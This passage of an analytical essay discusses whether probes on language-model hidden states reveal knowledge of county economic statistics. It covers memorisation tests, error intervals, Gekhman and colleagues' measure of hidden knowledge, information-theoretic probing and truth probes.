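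Testing the probe on figures published after the training cut-off does not fully rule out memorisation, because many county statistics change slowly. A model that had memorised the 2019 unemployment rates could rank counties quite well by their 2025 rates without being able to estimate an unpublished statistic. The probe should therefore have to predict the later figures more accurately than the latest figures published before the cut-off do.

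Figures that were never public would be a stricter test. Ludwig and colleagues recommend confidential documents for this reason, and Buckmann and colleagues suggest trying their method on proprietary data. A statistical office may be especially well placed to run such a test, because it often holds small-area figures that it doesn't publish. It could run an open model on its own computers and compare the estimates with those figures. This would deal with memorisation and show how the method performs on values that were withheld for a real reason.

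The estimates also need error intervals. The simplest method uses the errors in held-out states. If 90 per cent of those errors are below 2 points, the office reports each estimate plus or minus 2 points. But this works only if the missing counties resemble the tested ones. To check, the office would have to find the true values for a random sample of the missing counties, for example with a small survey.

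The same sample can correct an average. Suppose the estimates for 1,000 missing counties average 3.0 per cent, and in a random sample of 50 of those counties they are on average 0.9 percentage points too low. The corrected average is 3.9 per cent. If the individual errors have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the standard error is 1.5/√50, or about 0.21, and the 95 per cent interval is roughly 3.5 to 4.3 per cent.

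Ludwig and colleagues tested this kind of correction on regressions that used language models' topic labels for 5,000 bills. With true labels for 250 of the bills, the corrected 95 per cent intervals contained the correct coefficient about as often as they should, whereas uncorrected intervals often missed it. Results were similar with as few as 125 true labels. Combining the true labels with the models' imperfect ones also gave more precise estimates than using the true labels alone.

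The office should also check errors separately by region, size and type of place. The average error can be zero even when estimates are too high in poor counties and too low in rich ones, which would matter if the estimates were used to allocate public money. The 2,500 or so counties in a training set are enough for such checks in the US, but the 27 countries in the European data are too few to provide much evidence about any one kind of country.

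Finally, studies should compare the probe with looking the figure up. The Bank's researchers downloaded all their data from public sources, so a probe has no practical advantage over looking up those exact figures. In *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had four language models with web search estimate 16 national US statistics every hour before their official release. Over six months, the models were roughly as accurate as professional forecasters, though their accuracy varied widely between statistics. Once an agency had released a figure, the estimates quickly moved to the published value.

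Even if nobody has published a county figure, a search might find last year's rate, the state's average or a local news report. A fair test would compare a probe with an estimate from that material on both accuracy and cost. Computing hidden states for every US county costs less than ten cents, so a probe might be worth using even if it were slightly less accurate, provided its users knew how large its errors were.

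## Do these results show that models know more than they say?

Buckmann and colleagues conclude that language models "know more than they say". Suppose a probe estimates Kern County's mortgage delinquency rate better than the model's written answer does. There are three ways this could happen:

- The model stores the figure. Kern's rate was in its training data, and the hidden state contains it.
- The model has general knowledge from which it could estimate the figure. It stores facts about Kern, such as its incomes and industries, and also how such facts relate to missed mortgage payments.
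- The probe does the estimating. The model stores facts about Kern, but the probe learns from its labels how those facts relate to missed payments.

It is fair to say that the model knows Kern's rate if it stores the figure. But the probe may instead be estimating the rate from other things the model knows about Kern, in which case the estimate exists only once someone has trained the probe.

Testing on held-out states does not separate these explanations, because a probe could succeed there under any of them. They make different predictions elsewhere.

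| Explanation | Exact figures | Places whose figure nobody has published | Small training sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model stores the figure | Possible, if the probe can decode digits | No better than a guess | Enough, if the figure is easy to decode |
| The model has general knowledge | Approximate only | Approximate estimates | Enough, and the model's own answers may replace true labels |
| The probe does the estimating | Approximate only | Approximate estimates, if the learned relation holds there | Enough only if the relation is simple |

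Population is the only statistic for which exact recall gives clear evidence that the models store the figures. The probe's approximate estimates do not rule out stored figures for other statistics, because a linear probe is poorly suited to reading exact digits.

The Bank's researchers tested only published figures. A partial substitute for testing unpublished ones would be to train and test a probe on prompts that describe each county's incomes, industries and location without naming it. If the estimates were about as accurate as before, and the model did not recognise the counties, stored figures would not be needed to explain the estimates.

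A probe's success with a small training set is weaker evidence than it seems that the model already holds the statistics. With 25 labels, the probe beat the text output on most variables. It probably couldn't learn much economics from 25 counties, but it may need to learn very little. If two quantities are unrelated, their correlation in a sample of 25 has a standard error of about 1/√24, or 0.2. So if one prominent trait in the hidden states, such as prosperity, has a correlation of 0.7 with the statistic, 25 labels are enough to find it.

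The best evidence for general knowledge comes from the network that learned from Llama's own written figures and became more accurate than they were. True values for the other statistics were not enough by themselves, so much of what the network learned about the target must have come from Llama's answers. This means that for many statistics, Llama already linked the facts to the figure at least roughly.

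The results for business establishments are harder to interpret, because the model's written figures were useless but the probe still did fairly well. Either the probe learned the link from its labels, or the model has a link that it does not express in its answers.

### A definition of hidden knowledge

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, define hidden knowledge in a way that researchers can measure. They take a question with a set of plausible answers, some correct and some wrong, and a function *S* that gives each answer a score. The model's knowledge, relative to that function, is the share of pairs in which the correct answer scores higher than the wrong one:

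*K* = (number of pairs with *S*(correct) > *S*(wrong)) / (number of all correct–wrong pairs)

They average *K* over different wordings of a question, then over many questions. An external scoring function may use only the model's token probabilities, while an internal one may also use hidden states. A model has hidden knowledge if some internal function has a higher average *K* than every external function, by a margin large enough to rule out chance.

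One of their example questions is which company produces the Volvo B58. This is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but B58 is also the name of a BMW engine. The table gives the scores for Gemma 2 9B.

| Answer | Correct? | Probability of writing it | Probability of judging it correct | Probe's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
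| Volvo Buses | yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| BMW engines | no | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | no | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| *K* | | 3/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

Pairing each of the two correct answers with each of the four wrong ones gives eight pairs. The model is more likely to write "Volvo" than three of the wrong answers, but it is not more likely to write "Volvo Buses" than any of them. *K*, the share of pairs in which the correct answer scores higher, is therefore 3/8. The ranking improves when the model is asked whether a proposed answer is correct, but only the probe ranks both correct answers above all the wrong ones.

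#### The experiment

Gekhman and colleagues tested Llama 3 8B, which is also the Bank's main model, as well as Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B. Each model answered about 1,700 questions about who a person is married to, who wrote a book, which record label a musician is with and which company makes a product. The researchers chose these topics because the answers are hard to guess. They sampled 1,000 answers per question and had another language model compare them with the true answer. When the true answer was not among the 1,000, they added it.

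Their probe is a linear classifier that takes the hidden state after the question and a proposed answer, and estimates the probability that the answer is correct. They compared it with three external functions: the probability that the model generates the answer, the same probability adjusted for length, and the probability that the model labels the answer correct when asked.

The probe had the highest average *K* for every model and every type of question. On average, its *K* was 40 per cent higher than that of the best external function (for example, 0.84 rather than 0.60). The gap was 57 per cent for Gemma but only 14 per cent for Llama.

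In 7.2 per cent of questions, the probe ranked the true answer above every wrong answer, even though none of the 1,000 samples was correct and the model gave the true answer a probability below 1 per cent. This suggests that the hidden states contain something specific about the fact. However, the wrong answers came from the model and the right one came from a database, so if the model tends to make up names, the probe could gain an advantage by distinguishing real names from invented ones. Adding real spouses of other people, or real people who wrote other books, to the candidates would test this.

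Using the probe to select answers recovered only a little of this knowledge. The models' usual answers, built by taking the most probable token at each step, were correct 21.2 per cent of the time. Choosing the answer with the highest probe score from the 1,000 samples raised accuracy to 23.7 per cent. Accuracy would have been 32.0 per cent if the samples had always included the correct answer.

### Ranking answers and estimating a statistic

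*K* compares possible answers to one question, while the Bank's Spearman correlation compares estimates for different places, so the two can disagree completely. Orange County's unemployment rate was 2.8 per cent. In the invented example from the beginning, the model wrote 3.1 and the probe gave 3.5. Suppose the candidates are 2.8, 3.1, 3.5, 4.5 and 7.8, and each scores higher the closer it is to the estimate.

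The correct figure, 2.8, is closer to the probe's 3.5 than two of the four wrong candidates are (4.5 and 7.8), so the probe's *K* is 2/4. It is closer to the written answer of 3.1 than every wrong candidate except 3.1 itself, so the written answer's *K* is 3/4. A probe that doubled every county's correct rate would give 5.6 for Orange County. All four wrong candidates are closer to 5.6 than 2.8 is, so *K* would be zero for this county, although the probe's Spearman correlation over all counties would be perfect.

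The two probes also learn different things from their labels. Gekhman and colleagues labelled answers as correct or incorrect and removed overlapping facts from the training questions. A probe can't learn who wrote one book from a label on a proposed author of another book. It has to learn how correct answers differ from wrong ones in the hidden states, and the fact itself must come from the model. At most, the probe could learn general clues from the labels, such as that spouses usually come from the same country. The Bank's labels are the statistics themselves, so its probe can learn from them which kinds of county have high delinquency. It is therefore much more plausible that the probe does the estimating in the Bank's study.

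Gekhman and colleagues' definition also sets a higher standard, because hidden states have to beat every external function, whereas the Bank's main comparison uses a single written figure for each place. Gekhman and colleagues could test only three functions, so a better one might still close the gap. For Llama, asking the model to check answers worked much better than relying on the probability that it would write them, which accounts for the small gap of 14 per cent.

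A researcher could run a similar test with the Bank's data by asking Llama which of two counties has the higher delinquency rate, putting each pair in both orders, and ranking the counties by how often the model picks them. If that ranking were as good as the probe's, the information would not be hidden by this definition. The success of Li and colleagues' regression on written ratings of cities is some evidence that it is not hidden.

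### A county's name already contains the information

It might seem safer to drop the word "know" and say that the hidden states contain information about delinquency. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, showed why this is too weak a claim. The standard measure of how much a representation *R* reveals about a target *T* is mutual information:

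I(*T*; *R*) = H(*T*) − H(*T* | *R*)

Here H(*T*) is the uncertainty about the target, and H(*T* | *R*) is the uncertainty that remains for someone who has *R* and knows exactly how *R* relates to *T*. Suppose two of four counties have high delinquency and two have low. The uncertainty about a randomly chosen county is one bit. If we number the counties 1 to 4 at random, anyone with the list of rates can look up the rate for each number, so no uncertainty remains. An arbitrary number therefore contains the full bit of information about delinquency.

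The same goes for hidden states. The model computes them from the prompt, and a computation cannot add information about the target to its input (the data-processing inequality). If different prompts produce different hidden states, the computation doesn't lose any information either, so the words "Kern County, California" contain exactly as much information about Kern's delinquency rate as the hidden state does. A network with random weights would generally preserve this information too.

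Pimentel and colleagues made this argument about probing BERT, an early language model, for grammatical properties such as parts of speech. They concluded that there is "no difference" between a probe learning a task and a representation encoding it. On this view, there is no distinction between general knowledge in the model and estimation by the probe. They added that researchers needed a formal definition of how easily information can be extracted.

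#### Counting the labels

Pimentel and Cotterell (2021), in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, proposed a measure that depends on the number of labels. They imagine a learner that has seen *N* labelled examples and ask how much the representation improves its predictions:

I(*R* → *T* | *N* labels) = H(*T* | *N* labels) − H(*T* | *R*, *N* labels)

In this formula, H is the learner's average surprise at the true values, measured as the negative logarithm of the probability it gave them. Without labels, the difference is zero because the learner starts with the same predictions whether or not it has the representation. As the number of labels grows without limit, the difference approaches the mutual information if the learner can represent the true relation. In between, the difference can be negative. In Pimentel and Cotterell's experiments on grammar, BERT's long vectors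 made predictions worse when labels were very scarce, because the learner overfitted.

Hidden states pass this test, but arbitrary county numbers do not, since knowing the rates of 25 numbered counties doesn't help predict the rate of the 26th from its number. The Bank's learning curves are the right kind of evidence because they show how accurately a probe trained on a given number of labels predicts statistics for unseen places.

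The amount of information extracted can be modest. If estimates and true values follow a joint normal distribution with Pearson correlation *r*, the estimates provide −½ log₂(1 − *r*²) bits about the true values. For mortgage delinquency, *r* is 0.69, which gives 0.47 bits. That is about half of what one would learn from being reliably told whether a county's rate is above the median. The county's name, in the earlier sense, completely determines the published rate.

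Success with few labels is evidence that economically similar places have similar hidden states. Static word vectors share this property to some extent, so researchers should also compare how many labels each needs. They could plot the probe's accuracy at 25, 50 and 100 labels for hidden states, static vectors and a table of public characteristics. Pimentel and colleagues similarly compared BERT with a baseline that had the words but not the sentence around them. BERT provided at most 12 per cent more information than the baseline about the grammatical relation between two words.

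If a probe trained on hidden states needed fewer labels than the alternatives, we could reasonably say that the language model had made the statistic easier to extract. We still wouldn't know whether the model had already estimated the statistic or had only encoded the facts in a form that a probe could easily use.

### Truth, uncertainty and belief

Researchers also train probes to tell true statements or answers from false ones. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2024), Orgad and colleagues used such a probe to pick the best of 30 answers from a model, according to Gekhman and colleagues. When a probe picks a correct answer over the wrong one that the model usually gives, the hidden states contain information about correctness that the usual answer does not reflect.

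That clue may only be the model's uncertainty. Gekhman and colleagues point out that recognising a wrong answer does not require knowing the right one. Suppose a researcher trains a truth probe on a model's answers to many questions. Most of the correct answers will come from questions the model knows the answer to, and most of the wrong ones from questions it doesn't. The probe could then succeed by detecting whether a question is familiar to the model.

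To avoid this, they trained their probe mostly on questions that the model could answer. For each question, they used the model's correct answer and a wrong answer sampled from it. They also tested whether the probe could rank answers to the same question, where knowing that the model is unsure about the question does not help.

Levinstein and Herrmann (2024) doubt that truth probes measure belief, and Barenholtz cites them for evidence that such probes fail to generalise in basic ways. A probe that classifies "Paris is in France" as true should classify "Paris is not in France" as false. If it classifies both as true, it may have learned something that only correlated with truth in its training examples, such as how familiar the combination of words is.

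Beliefs also normally influence what someone says. Interventions on Gemma 2 9B showed that a truth probe can rely heavily on features that have little effect on the model's output. Gekhman and colleagues' design deals with the problem of uncertainty, but it does not test whether the model uses what the probe finds. Their definition also does not check whether the model knows related facts. For example, someone who knows that Paris is the capital of France should also know that Paris is in France.

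### Disagreements about facts and about the word "know"

Buckmann and colleagues have a stronger case than their title suggests, because their argument does not require the model to have stored the figures. They say that a model that has never encountered a county's delinquency rate may still have a general understanding of US counties that could inform an estimate. The gains from Llama's own answers and the probe's success within individual states both support this.

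Gekhman and colleagues can make a more specific claim because they apply the same measure to hidden states and outputs, and their labels don't contain the facts they test. Their best evidence is the correct answers that the probe ranked first but the model never wrote in 1,000 attempts. But these answers are names of people and companies, so the finding doesn't establish that models also have hidden knowledge of county statistics.

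Sceptics can accept that probes work without concluding that models understand what the probes find. Altmeyer and colleagues applied principal component analysis to US government bond yields and found that the first two components closely followed the average level of yields and the gap between long-term and short-term rates. Economists find these components useful, but they don't conclude that principal component analysis understands the bond market. Barenholtz makes a similar point with static word vectors, which also predict dates and places.

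On the Bank's study, the sceptics' argument is that text about counties reflects their economies, so any good summary of the text will correlate with economic statistics, and the probe learns from the labels how to turn that summary into estimates. The sceptics can add that in the number-comparison task, fine-tuning on the same labels closed most of the gap between the probe and the model's text answers.

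Some critics go further and argue that a system trained just to predict text can only reproduce patterns. Keller and Eisenmann reply that this misunderstands optimisation, because a simple training objective does not limit the complexity of the resulting processes. Their argument is a reason not to rule out knowledge in advance, but it is not evidence that a particular probe has found any.

Three of the disagreements are about facts, and experiments could settle them:

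- Do hidden states predict economic statistics better than static vectors and public characteristics do, given the same labels?
- Can any method that uses only the model's outputs match the probe?
- Does the written figure change as predicted when someone changes the information that the probe reads?

Other disagreements would remain even if everyone accepted the same answers. Suppose the hidden state contains the incomes and industries in Kern, a probe can turn them into a good estimate of its delinquency rate, and the model never makes that estimate itself. Buckmann and colleagues could say that the model knows more than it says. A sceptic could say that the model contains useful facts and the probe produced the estimate. They would predict the same result in every experiment and disagree only about how to describe it.

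If an economist knows Kern County well but has never worked out its mortgage delinquency rate, people would say that she knows a lot about the county, including things that bear on missed payments, but not that she knows the rate. By the same standard, the claim that the model knows more about Kern than its answer shows needs much less evidence than the claim that it knows Kern's delinquency rate.
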